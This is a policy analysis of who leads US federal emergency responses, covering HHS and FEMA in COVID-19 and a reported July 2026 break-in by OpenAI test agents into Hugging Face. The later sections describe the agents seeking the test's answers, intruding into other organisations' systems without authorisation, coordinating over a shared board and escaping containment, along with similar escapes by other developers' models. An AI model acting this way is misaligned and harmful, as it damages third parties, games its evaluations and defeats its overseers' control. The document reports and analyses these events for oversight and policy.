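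Before the simulation, officials disagreed about what it meant for HHS to lead. Some thought HHS was the only lead agency, while others thought it led the medical work and FEMA led on the pandemic's other consequences. The players followed the second reading, and other agencies and the states then didn't know which of the two to report to. On the third day, participants in an online NSC meeting attended by 24 agencies were still unsure whether HHS or FEMA was the lead, and whether their tasks would arrive as FEMA mission assignments or as agreements with HHS.

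The confusion reached the White House too. Senior officials had agreed beforehand that HHS would write a single government-wide briefing for the NSC. HHS sent one on the first day. On the second day FEMA sent its own, in its usual format and with some different information, and senior officials did not know which to use.

HHS and FEMA also tracked requests on computer systems that could not exchange data. Staff had to copy a question by hand from FEMA's system into HHS's, watch for an answer, and copy it back. States were unsure whether to send requests to HHS's emergency preparedness office or to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also part of HHS. Some states never received a reply, and others resent requests because nobody had acknowledged them.

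HHS concluded that it had neither the authority nor the money to lead. Unlike FEMA after a Stafford Act declaration, it could not give other departments mission assignments. It had no money ready to reimburse them under the Economy Act, and it could request only services that it had the authority to carry out or buy itself. Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccines alone at $6.2 billion. An emergency request to Congress could take two months or more to produce usable funds.

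HHS wrote this report about its own shortage of power and money, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But FEMA later cited the same gap in its review of the COVID-19 response. The exercise was also artificial in some ways. By day 47 of a real pandemic, for example, officials would probably have settled who should join which conference call.

Rivalry does not seem to have caused the confusion. HHS and FEMA leaders met daily, drew a diagram of how their organisations should fit together, and rearranged their morning briefings so that staff could use both. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on matters beyond health, such as what it should ask other departments to do, but often got no answer before the exercise ended.

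HHS recommended that the government write down how HHS would lead, direct and pay for a response, and that the NSC reconcile PPD-44 with HSPD-5. In March 2020 HuffPost, citing a New York Times report, wrote that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The government had little time to make the larger changes, because the final report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. Smaller problems, such as the rival briefings and unconnected computer systems, had been known since August 2019.

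### From the health secretary to the vice president to FEMA

The leadership of the real response changed several times in less than five months:

- On 29 January President Trump set up the White House Coronavirus Task Force, with Alex Azar, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, as chairman. Two days later Azar declared a public health emergency.
- On 26 February the President put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force.
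- On 13 March the President declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act and announced that HHS would remain the lead agency, with FEMA in support.
- On 18 March the President and Vice President told Peter Gaynor, the head of FEMA, that his agency would lead. FEMA took over the next day.
- On 15 June the groups that ran much of the operational work returned to HHS control.

Pence's appointment put him in charge of the White House task force, but HHS kept the title of lead agency for another three weeks. The pandemic plans were written for a response run by a lead agency and did not provide for a White House task force under the Vice President.

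HHS and FEMA finished adapting their pandemic plan to COVID-19 on 13 March, the day of the emergency declaration. FEMA's review of its own work, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), records that this version also named HHS as the lead. The White House overturned that choice five days later.

The declaration settled the legal question of whether the Stafford Act could cover a pandemic. Players in Crimson Contagion had doubted that it could, because presidents had used the Act against a disease only in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. According to Lindsay and Painter's study for Congress, *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, Trump's declaration was the first nationwide emergency a president had declared under the Act on his own initiative. Within weeks he had also declared major disasters in every state and territory.

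The declaration also made it less clear who was in charge. PPD-44's rules for a lead agency do not apply to operations under the Stafford Act, and the directive has no provision for what happens to an existing lead once the President invokes the Act. Between 13 and 18 March, an official could reasonably have doubted whether HHS still led the response, even without hearing any rumour of a change.

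### How the change affected federal staff

FEMA based its review on 244 interviews, 44 group debriefings and more than 7,000 survey responses. The review covers events through the end of September 2020. It does not assess HHS or the White House, so it describes only FEMA's side of the handover in detail.

Senior officials told the reviewers that lines of authority had been clear, but many people below them disagreed. Staff at FEMA's national operations centre had heard the 13 March announcement that HHS was in charge. Some did not know about Gaynor's conversation with the President or the 19 March video call at which governors learned of the change, so they continued to treat HHS as the lead.

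FEMA also shared more authority with HHS than the change of lead suggested. From 20 March, a Unified Coordination Group of four senior officials made the main decisions about scarce medical supplies. Its members were Gaynor and three officials from HHS, including one from CDC. FEMA had never before used such a group to coordinate federal agencies at the national level. Staff often did not know which decisions they had to send to the group and which they could make themselves.

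HHS had also created eight task forces for work such as testing, medical supplies and data, and it transferred them to FEMA on 19 March. Medical and military specialists ran most of them and had rarely worked within FEMA's system for organising an emergency response. Most task forces had one leader from FEMA and one from HHS, but members could not tell whether the two were equals or one was the other's deputy. According to the review, this uncertainty "led to conflicting orders".

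The task forces for supplies and data often received instructions directly from the White House task force, and sometimes from FEMA's operations chief as well. Senior leaders thought the operations centre had been included in those contacts. It took two or three weeks to define how the task forces fitted into the centre, and meanwhile some of them duplicated the work of its existing sections.

Public statements took longer to approve. The Vice President's office had the final say over any FEMA statement likely to have a national impact, which is not normal practice in a disaster. Staff sent the same draft through several channels because they did not know which one was correct. FEMA's regional offices sometimes had to check the agency's public website to find out what they could tell the states.

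FEMA found that most of these problems eased as people learned their roles. The handover probably did the most harm in late March and early April, when hospitals were short of equipment and states were sending requests much faster than usual.

### Supply orders, data and the states

Formal requests for federal resources rose from 2,068 in 2019 to 8,973 by October 2020. Some states asked for 60 days' worth of supplies when the country was struggling to find enough for a week. FEMA could fill only part of many orders, so it had to split them, and states had to track several deliveries for one request.

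The requests for ventilators show how little officials knew about real needs:

| Date in 2020 | Ventilators |
|---|---|
| March, when HHS began sending them out | 16,600 ready in the national stockpile |
| 16 to 31 March | 133,239 requested by states, territories and tribes |
| 12 May | 29,192 in use, out of 106,069 reported nationwide |

States had reason to request more ventilators than they needed, because reliable forecasts did not yet exist and a shortage could have killed patients. On 1 April FEMA began requiring states to support each request with figures on their existing supply, hospital occupancy and ability to open new intensive care beds. By mid-April the expected shortage had not occurred, and doctors had learned that some patients did better with other kinds of breathing support.

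FEMA processed the requests on WebEOC, the system that had caused trouble in Crimson Contagion. Many states emailed their requests instead, and regional staff had to type them in. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, found that the data in WebEOC were too unreliable to guide decisions about who should receive protective equipment and ventilators. FEMA had not set up proper checks on the requests. The audit also found that FEMA's strategic documents did not clearly describe responsibilities for leading the federal response.

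FEMA, HHS and the Defense Department's supply agency each tracked resources on a separate system, and the systems did not share data. States therefore had trouble finding out what was coming and when. HHS and FEMA had seen this problem between their own systems the previous August, so the change of lead did not create it. But the change made sharing information between the two agencies more important while people still had to copy it by hand.

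FEMA also ran Project Airbridge, which flew in medical supplies from abroad on 249 flights between 29 March and 30 June. The flights cut shipping time from 30 to 45 days by sea to about five. FEMA counted 1.7 billion items, but the inspector general put the figure at about 1.1 billion and the cost at $237.6 million, HSToday reported. The inspector general also found that the goods did not always go to the places that most needed them. FEMA had not properly defined the project's requirements, so it had little control over what the private distributors did.

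States often did not know which federal fund would pay for a request or what share they would have to pay themselves. Some bypassed FEMA's regional administrators and appealed directly to the White House. FEMA says such appeals are common in disasters, so they aren't good evidence that the handover had damaged relations with the states.

### The case for moving the lead

HHS's own exercise provides a good argument for moving the lead from HHS to FEMA. It had shown that HHS could not assign work to other departments or pay them for it, whereas FEMA could do both once the President had declared an emergency. FEMA also had ten regional offices and staff working inside most state emergency agencies. It used one national mission assignment for each federal partner, when its usual method could have required more than 50.

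By the end of September, FEMA had committed more than $53.8 billion to help states, territories and tribes. Of that, $42 billion went to replace lost wages, so the total overstates the importance of FEMA's role as lead. The rest included $3.2 billion for protective equipment and other medical supplies, and $2.1 billion for temporary medical facilities and staff.

The emergency declaration alone could have provided much of this. For five days after 13 March, the government had the money and powers of the Stafford Act while HHS still led the response, and FEMA could have issued mission assignments in support of HHS. The better argument for the transfer is that FEMA was used to managing large operations with many agencies, while HHS had often not answered requests for guidance by the end of the four-day Crimson Contagion exercise.

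FEMA had weaknesses of its own as a lead. It was already handling 43 open disasters with more than 5,000 staff deployed, and it was not ready to staff its operations centre through a long pandemic. It had little experience with medical supplies and still needed HHS for medical expertise. In a hurricane, FEMA usually brings in supplies from undamaged parts of the country, but in the pandemic every state needed the same supplies.

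Moving the lead was probably a reasonable decision. Much of the confusion that followed came from making the change without a plan, during a surge in cases, and without telling everyone involved. There is no way to know how HHS would have done with FEMA's full support, because that arrangement lasted less than a week.

### HHS on the high-risk list

On 27 January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its high-risk list, which covers programmes vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or that need to be transformed. GAO's *For the Federal Response to COVID-19, Significant Improvements Are Needed* (2022) called the designation a "significant step". According to Associated Press (2022), it brought no immediate penalty but was a signal to Congress to watch the department closely.

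GAO's reasons long predated FEMA's takeover. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO's summary of later testimony, described "persistent, systemic problems" in how HHS had led emergencies for more than a decade. GAO had found weaknesses during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Ebola, Zika and several hurricanes. Its 2022 report criticised HHS for failing to collect complete and consistent data and to communicate clearly with its partners and the public.

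HHS had also been slow to act on GAO's advice. By January 2022, it had carried out 33 of GAO's 115 recommendations and 72 were still outstanding, 49 of them about COVID-19, according to Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*. By April 2023, GAO had made 155 recommendations and HHS had yet to carry out 91, or 59 percent, down slightly from 63 percent in January 2022 (GAO, 2023).

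In September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS work with FEMA, with which it had shared the response, on plans for relieving supply shortages during the rest of the pandemic. This was one of the recommendations that HHS had still not carried out by January 2022. *HHS falling short in handling public health crises, GAO says*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes GAO's conclusion that this failure had contributed to that month's shortages.

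The designation supports the argument that HHS was struggling to lead before March 2020. It also shows that moving operations to FEMA for three months did not fix HHS's problems, and HHS had to lead again afterwards.

### Separating leadership from the other causes

Equipment would have been scarce under any leader. GAO reported in September 2020 that supplies were still short because the United States made little of what it needed and global demand was high. The Crimson Contagion exercise had predicted this. Better coordination could have gotten the available masks to the right hospitals sooner, but there still would not have been enough for all of them in March.

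The testing problems began while HHS still had the lead, so FEMA's takeover cannot have caused them. In February, many of the first test kits that CDC sent to public health laboratories gave unreliable results, and for weeks officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. The lack of tests later made FEMA's job harder, because it had to divide up supplies using incomplete information about where people were ill.

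Elected officials made many of the decisions that affected how the virus spread. The White House issued guidelines on social distancing and reopening, while state and local governments decided when to close businesses and whether to require masks. Many states eased their restrictions in May, then reversed course when cases surged in late June and early July. A different lead agency could not have made these decisions, though it might have given the officials better advice.

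Federal reviewers also blamed different things for the poor distribution of PPE. In an early audit draft, the inspector general blamed FEMA's data management rather than the White House task force, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Data management issues hurt FEMA's PPE distribution in early pandemic*. Staff interviewed for FEMA's own review said they received orders from both FEMA and the White House. Unreliable request data would have distorted deliveries whoever was in charge, so the audit does not show that the chain of command worked well.

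## The Hugging Face breach, July 2026: the federal response to a developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI later described the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. It was also the first public test of who leads the federal response when an American developer's own software carries out an attack. OpenAI was in much the same position as BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, except that no federal officer could give OpenAI orders.

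### From the break-in to the August reports

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's database. These were the main events:

- From 11 to 13 July the agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems, until the company's security team stopped them.
- On 16 July Hugging Face, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. It did not know whose.
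- On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly.
- In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published their own findings about the agents' behaviour.

Chris Painter, METR's president, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, he said, and about 700 took part in the attack.

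The known damage was modest for an operation of that size. The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. But The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI partly reconciled these accounts in the August report, writing that a monitoring alert on 19 July prompted an internal investigation and that it connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared evidence.

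### Which federal bodies knew

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies" but did not name them. According to Reuters' sources, the company had called the FBI before OpenAI told it about the agents. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. If the FBI was among those agencies, it knew about the attack at least four days before anyone knew who was behind it.

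On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the President's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The Reuters report, which CNA published as *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, did not identify who had briefed him. Fox Business also reported the monitoring that day, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has no assigned role under PPD-41. The NSC's cyber staff may also have been working on the incident, but the official's public comment was about a technology adviser.

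CISA made no known public statement about the breach. It may still have helped in private, and the FBI should have notified it, as it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. CISA later worked publicly on a related problem, leading voluntary guidance with the NSA on securing the environments where developers test models, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, October 2026). Even then, the White House left CISA off its new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

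Companies had reason to be unsure about CISA before July. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026), two anonymous sources said the agency had taken a secondary role in the administration's response to the hacking abilities of new AI models. An anonymous industry source added that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder to know whom to share threat information with.

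It is less clear whether OpenAI informed any US agency. Its July announcement and its updates of 28 and 29 July do not name one that it had told. Neither does the technical report's account of its initial response, which names Hugging Face, a software supplier, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI could have spoken to officials without saying so publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July, but according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) he was there to push for the rapid release of the company's latest model.

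Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the agency was still finalising the regulation in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). The law also places the duty on the organisation that suffers an incident, so it would not clearly require a developer to report what its agents had done to someone else.

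Neither company mentioned a Cyber UCG in its July statements. This is only weak evidence that none was formed for this breach, because officials rarely acknowledged the groups that the first Trump administration formed, and the agencies could have met without either company.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but a victim that doesn't notice depends on the developer to tell it, as an Australian case showed. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in notifying the Australian government. On 29 September, about three months after the intrusion, Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its models had entered Australian government systems. A federal lead with a duty to collect such reports could have warned Australia, but only if OpenAI had found the intrusion and reported it.

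### Whether the breach was significant

The breach was clearly a cyber incident under PPD-41, because the agents had compromised the confidentiality of information on Hugging Face's computers. A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm, so whether the breach qualified is arguable and depends partly on when officials assessed it.

On 16 July, officials could have known that an unidentified attacker had taken credentials from Hugging Face, whose files many developers download and run. A foreign intelligence service with those credentials might have planned to tamper with the files, as the SolarWinds intruders had tampered with Orion. Hugging Face had already checked its published software and found it clean, but it did not yet know whether the attacker had reached customer data.

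By 21 July there was less reason to expect wider harm, because OpenAI had identified the agents as its own and said that all the evidence suggested they were after the answers to a test. The criterion in PPD-41 is harm, not novelty, so the incident was not significant merely because OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, called it a "watershed moment", according to Jamison (2026). A reasonable official could have placed it at either Level 2 or Level 3 on the severity scale, and of the two only Level 3 counts as significant.

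The argument for significance became stronger when other cases emerged. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had three times escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta later reported a breach by its agents too. PPD-41 allows related incidents to qualify together, but it does not specify whether incidents count as related when they involve different developers' agents that had no common plan but had similar flaws in their training or testing.

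### Helping the victims

CISA would lead any asset response, but Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists, as Colonial Pipeline had in 2021, and may not have wanted federal help with its recovery.

Hugging Face did run into an unusual problem when its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model that it could download and run on its own machines. After the incident came to light, OpenAI gave it access to models with fewer restrictions. An asset response lead could have asked the major developers for such access on the first day, although PPD-41 would not have let CISA require them to grant it.

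The agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, making it a victim too, and had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of such services directly, and it reported flaws in a supplier's software to the supplier. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI, whose agents had caused the harm, did much of the work of finding others at risk and decided which victims to tell.

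### Investigating the company that could stop the agents

The FBI's two jobs in threat response are investigation and disruption. It can usually do both against a criminal gang by seizing the gang's servers, which disrupts the gang and provides evidence. But in this case, the people best able to stop the agents worked for the company under investigation.

The two companies identified the source of the attack themselves. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried that the intruder might have reached its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Nobody has said publicly whether the FBI had the server name. If it did, it might have identified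 the agents sooner by calling OpenAI.

Before the companies worked this out, intelligence agencies could have helped rule out a foreign government. Once OpenAI came forward, a federal investigation would have relied heavily on its records and staff. OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response, and the company hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist them. Companies often use this arrangement to keep findings confidential under legal privilege, which can slow the sharing of those findings with the government.

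Preserving evidence was another difficulty. OpenAI kept some of the agents' files, but it also wiped and rebuilt computers that the agents had compromised. Although that was sensible containment, an investigator would have wanted to be sure that someone had copied everything useful first. PPD-41's balance between investigation and recovery applies to a victim's computers, but these computers belonged to a possible suspect.

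A company that fears prosecution has a reason to choose its words carefully when responders need quick and complete answers. BP's engineers were similarly guarded with government scientists in 2010. None of this is evidence that OpenAI withheld anything from the FBI.

Hugging Face did not seem eager for a prosecution. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's support, though a reluctant victim makes their work harder. Delangue directly asked OpenAI's executives to provide $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and to make the details of the hack available for others in the industry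 to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Stopping the agents at their source

OpenAI took all the publicly known steps to stop the agents at their source:

- On 19 and 20 July it stopped the tests that were running, blocked the evaluation from starting again and cut off the research systems' outbound internet access.
- By 23 July it reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and it locked up the model weights.
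- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but agents were still taking over more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Chris Krebs, who led CISA in the first Trump administration, told Axios that organisations should ask whether they could spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast. A victim can do that only on its own network, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's research systems, which Hugging Face could not switch off.

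OpenAI had also made two important decisions before any outsider called for help. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked it to a run of the same test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the company discovered that agents had compromised an internal system. It took the system offline and made changes, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

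PPD-41 names no lead for decisions like these, and even the FBI would have needed OpenAI's consent or a legal order to have a model switched off. OpenAI agreed that the agents had to stop, so the government did not have to determine which official could compel it. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by agreeing, because the model responsible for much of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. A developer might resist for longer if officials wanted it to withdraw a product it depended on for revenue.

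### The question of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI had directed the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or knew on 11 July that they were doing so.

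Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's computer crime unit for cybersecurity, would not pursue a charge under current law. He told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that it was unclear whether amending the Act would help either, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that if a reader took the published accounts of the attack and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. Courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do on its behalf, partly because they can attribute an employee's intentions to the employer. They have no settled way to do the same with an AI agent, even one that appears to plan and conceal its actions.

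Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim it did not know its agents might behave this way, and that after a second, third or fourth incident, a developer has been warned.

This argument is weaker for the Hugging Face breach than for later ones, although OpenAI had seen agents misbehave on its own systems in the weeks before. Even for later breaches, knowing that an agent might break into something is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in.

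The uncertainty affects the response as well as any trial. To search a company's premises or records, the FBI generally needs a judge to find probable cause that someone committed a crime. On 16 July the breach looked like an ordinary hacking case. Five days later, the agents' developer said nobody had meant to hack anyone. The FBI could still investigate whether that was true, but compelling the company might have become harder just as the bureau learned where the agents were running.

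### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The public federal activity was oversight and enforcement. It began after OpenAI had shut the agents down, and it aimed to establish what had gone wrong and who should be held responsible.

On 31 July, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the breach, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already cited the breach as a reason to give more resources to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Testing models helps the government prepare for an incident, but leading the response is a different job.

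On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, CNA reported. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and accused it of redacting important details. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also complained that the outside reviewers had limited visibility into the events before and after the attack. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent a separate letter about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate.

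Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Much of the discussion was about liability. Hawley argued that a developer whose system causes damage should pay for it. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for cases where an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public.

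One witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, asked lawmakers to give infrastructure operators a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. He was speaking mainly for utilities, many of which lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. A small water company in the same position would have needed a federal lead more than Hugging Face, which had its own security team and could bring in specialists.

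The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on the day of the hearing. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Some lawyers think the FTC could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice, which would avoid the need to prove criminal intent. The FTC could then seek penalties or changes in a company's conduct, but it has no assigned role in coordinating the response to an emergency.

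A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was the first to go to court. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

By the time the House Oversight Committee held its own hearing on 2 December, models from several developers had carried out similar attacks. Democrats, who expected more influence in January after doing well in the midterm elections, promised investigations and new rules.

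Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said developers could not call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own security (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

Republicans wanted to know first where existing law fell short. Eric Burlison of Missouri pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft, although the first raises the problem of intent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law could require them to do so with reasonable care. That standard would not depend on what the agents intended.

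Morgan Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make developers report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators". He did not say which regulator should then take charge.

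## Federal AI assignments of 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the federal government had assigned AI security work to more than ten departments and White House offices. Several of the assigning documents name a lead for a particular task, such as testing models or getting software flaws repaired. None of the published ones names an agency to lead the federal response when someone steals an AI model or a model causes harm.

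### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025, shortly before the second Trump administration took office, CISA published a 33-page playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents (Smith, 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). A company can use the playbook's checklist to tell CISA's partnership with industry what happened, how it detected the problem, and which AI systems and users were affected. The playbook also lists what CISA might do with the information. Because it deals with cyber threats, it fits CISA's existing job of asset response and does not create a new lead role.

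The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" addresses the possibility that AI systems will fail and disrupt critical services or infrastructure. According to the slides by Raunak and Cihon, the plan would add AI to "existing incident response doctrine" in government and business. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, leads that work, and CAISI takes part.

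The plan therefore names NIST as the lead for writing standards, but NIST does not run emergency operations. Adding AI to existing doctrine also implies keeping its current leads, which works for an attack on a computer network but not for an incident that the doctrine assigns to nobody.

NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 and published a report on it in November. More than 400 people had taken part. They described several ways in which AI incidents differ from ordinary computer intrusions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*:

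- Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services.
- Ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour.
- An AI system may act differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did.

MeriTalk reported that participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. That would leave little time to choose a lead once an incident began. NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and logging, and to set up a group of specialists to exchange lessons and help with exercises. These steps should help organisations respond better, but NIST has no authority to put one federal agency in charge of others.

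### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology experts in government. The President planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony.

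He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes from the May draft. The government would have up to 30 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90, and the agencies running the process would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce.

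The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the main tasks as follows:

- CISA issues binding directives to protect civilian agencies' networks. It also helps states and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools.
- The Treasury forms an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and sets priorities for distributing patches.
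- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA together develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

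*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the order's tasks and the lead agency for each. The tasks were due by 2 July or 1 August, except for the prosecutions, which have no deadline. None of the tasks is to coordinate the response to an incident.

The clearinghouse comes closest to incident response, because fixing flaws is part of responding to an attack. If criminals used an AI model to exploit a new flaw in hospital software, the Treasury's clearinghouse could be deciding which patches should go out first while CISA warned hospitals under its asset response role. The order requires the Treasury to consult CISA in forming the clearinghouse but does not specify which of them would decide if they disagreed during an attack.

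The NSA's power to designate models does not let it control them. The section that creates this power rules out using it to require licensing or approval of new models. Developers can also decline to take part in the early-access process.

The process could miss some of the models most likely to cause a control incident. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. He wanted the NSA to consider those models too (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*). The following month, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did much of the damage at Hugging Face.

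### Commerce restricts a model

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The power it used is stronger than any the order gives to the NSA or the Treasury. The bureau apparently acted after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

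This shows that a federal agency can make a developer restrict a model quickly, without waiting for the voluntary testing process. Among the federal actions of 2026, it came closest to compulsory source containment. But the bureau was using its authority over exports, which probably would not let it stop a developer from running a model on its own computers if only American staff used it and no technology went abroad.

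The bureau has no assignment in Executive Order 14409 or in the national security memorandum that followed. An agency with useful legal power over a model may therefore be missing from the group that meets to manage an incident. In 2010 the Coast Guard could give BP orders because Congress had combined that power with the job of leading the response to an oil spill, but nobody has combined the two for AI.

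### The national security memorandum

On 5 June the President issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its public text defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation for, detection of, analysis of and recovery from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI ...", which includes both technical malfunctions and attacks.

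The public text never uses the term again and does not assign the job to anyone. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also called for a classified annex by early September. The annex could name a lead, but most developers and governors would have no way of knowing that in advance.

The definition is also narrow in that it mainly covers damage to an AI system or the loss of its data. An agent that works as well as before but breaks into someone else's network has not clearly suffered "performance degradation", though an official could call its behaviour a malfunction.

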